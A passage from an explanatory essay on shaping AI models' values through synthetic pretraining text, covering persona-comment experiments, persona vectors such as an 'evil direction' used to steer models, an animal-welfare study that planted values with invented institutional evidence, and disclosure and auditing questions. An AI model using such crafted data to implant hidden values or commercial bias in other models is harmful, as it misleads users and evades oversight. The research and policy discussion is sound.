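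The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary instruction examples unrelated to animals. The paper nevertheless lists among its contributions that the compassion survives conventional fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), a follow-up, reports that post-training erodes such values to different degrees in different domains. Both the 5,000 post-training examples and the 3,000 midtraining documents are tiny amounts by commercial standards.

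### Early or late

If the effects of late additions fade so easily, a developer might do better to add the text from the beginning. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, August 2026) tried this with 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. The researchers inserted short comments into existing web pages instead of writing new documents about AI. A language model read each page up to a random point, then wrote a few first-person sentences judging the content by a constitution the researchers had written. A marker before each comment indicated that the assistant was speaking.

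About 10% of documents received a comment. Half of the commented text came from pages that a classifier labeled harmful and half from ordinary pages. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added 0.55% to the corpus. If the gardener's post about blight had been one of the ordinary pages with a comment, the model would have learned both the advice and the assistant's opinion of it.

The researchers compared models trained on the comments throughout pretraining with one trained on them only in midtraining. Both approaches used exactly the same tokens, which makes this a much cleaner test of timing than the one in *Alignment Pretraining*. Early comments led to better answers on questions about the constitution and to less risky choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. Late comments gave no improvement on the dilemmas. The advantage of early comments grew from about 4 points in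 a smaller model to 19 in the larger one. Midtraining alone was at least as good for resisting attempts to trick the model into harmful answers.

The benefit depended on the post-training data. In the main experiment, the post-training answers came from the same generator as the comments and expressed the same constitution. Replacing them with ordinary answers to the same questions shrank the gains. Minder and colleagues call this link between the comments and the finished assistant "persona binding". Their post-training included no reinforcement learning, the stage at which OpenAI's gains faded, so the experiment doesn't show whether the early advantage would survive it.

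Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked inside a model to see when such characters form. They used saved copies of OLMo 3 7B from different points in its pretraining. They had each copy continue text about a character who was, for example, evil or harmless, and recorded its internal activity. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

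evil direction = average activity on evil text − average activity on harmless text

They then steered the model in this direction while it wrote about something else. If the text became noticeably more evil, the direction had captured the trait. Directions taken after only 0.22% of pretraining passed this test. Directions from those early checkpoints also steered the finished assistant, so post-training had not replaced them. But the directions changed during training, and the earliest pointed only roughly the same way as the final ones. Humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

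Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in Apertus, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one corpus. Their findings fit the idea that pretraining supplies a range of characters and post-training selects among them. But they didn't vary the training text, so they can't say which documents produced the evil direction. It may come far more from novels and forum arguments than from text about AI.

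### Who chooses the text

Machine-written documents have no author to ask for consent, at least directly. The model's future users have the most at stake, but whoever trains the model currently chooses its values. Anthropic wrote its own constitution, Minder and colleagues wrote theirs, and a small animal welfare group chose to train for compassion. Outsiders can also contribute. A group called Hyperstition curated hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AIs, and Tice and colleagues used some of them.

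The animal study shows why the choice needs scrutiny. Its documents took forms such as institutional reports and portrayed concern for animal welfare as a way to get better results, without ever telling the model to care about animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found appeals to trusted institutions especially effective. They concede in a footnote that compassion and efficiency can conflict. Someone who shares their aim might still object to pursuing it with invented evidence, and a company could use the same template to teach a model that the company's own products are the responsible choice.

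The word list used to filter text in *Alignment Pretraining* removed every page that named OpenAI, Anthropic or several AI safety organisations. If one of those companies used the list, it would train its model without any of the criticism that names the company. It would also gain little, because with the aligned documents in the mix, filtering lowered the final rate of misaligned choices only from 9% to 7%. Improving a model's alignment is therefore not a good reason for people to stop writing about the dangers of AI or to hide their work from crawlers.

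Neither the EU's nor California's disclosure rules require developers to explain what their synthetic text was meant to teach. A developer could therefore comply with both without mentioning a collection of stories designed to shape its model's values.

The case for requiring disclosure is stronger for this text than for web pages. The developer commissioned it, so publishing it doesn't expose strangers' private lives and usually doesn't infringe copyright. The drawback is that later crawls would collect the published documents, including any that closely resemble safety tests, and other models would train on them. Developers could avoid most of this problem by publishing only the guiding document, the instructions to the generator, the number of tokens and the stage of training, and letting auditors see the rest.

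Auditors would still have to test the model. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could read a fine-tuning dataset and predict whether it would make a given model misbehave in a given way. Two leading models, asked directly, were right about half the time on a balanced set, no better than chance. A purpose-built system that also used results from earlier training runs reached about 70%. Those datasets had about a thousand examples each, and nobody has shown that such forecasts are possible for a pretraining corpus.
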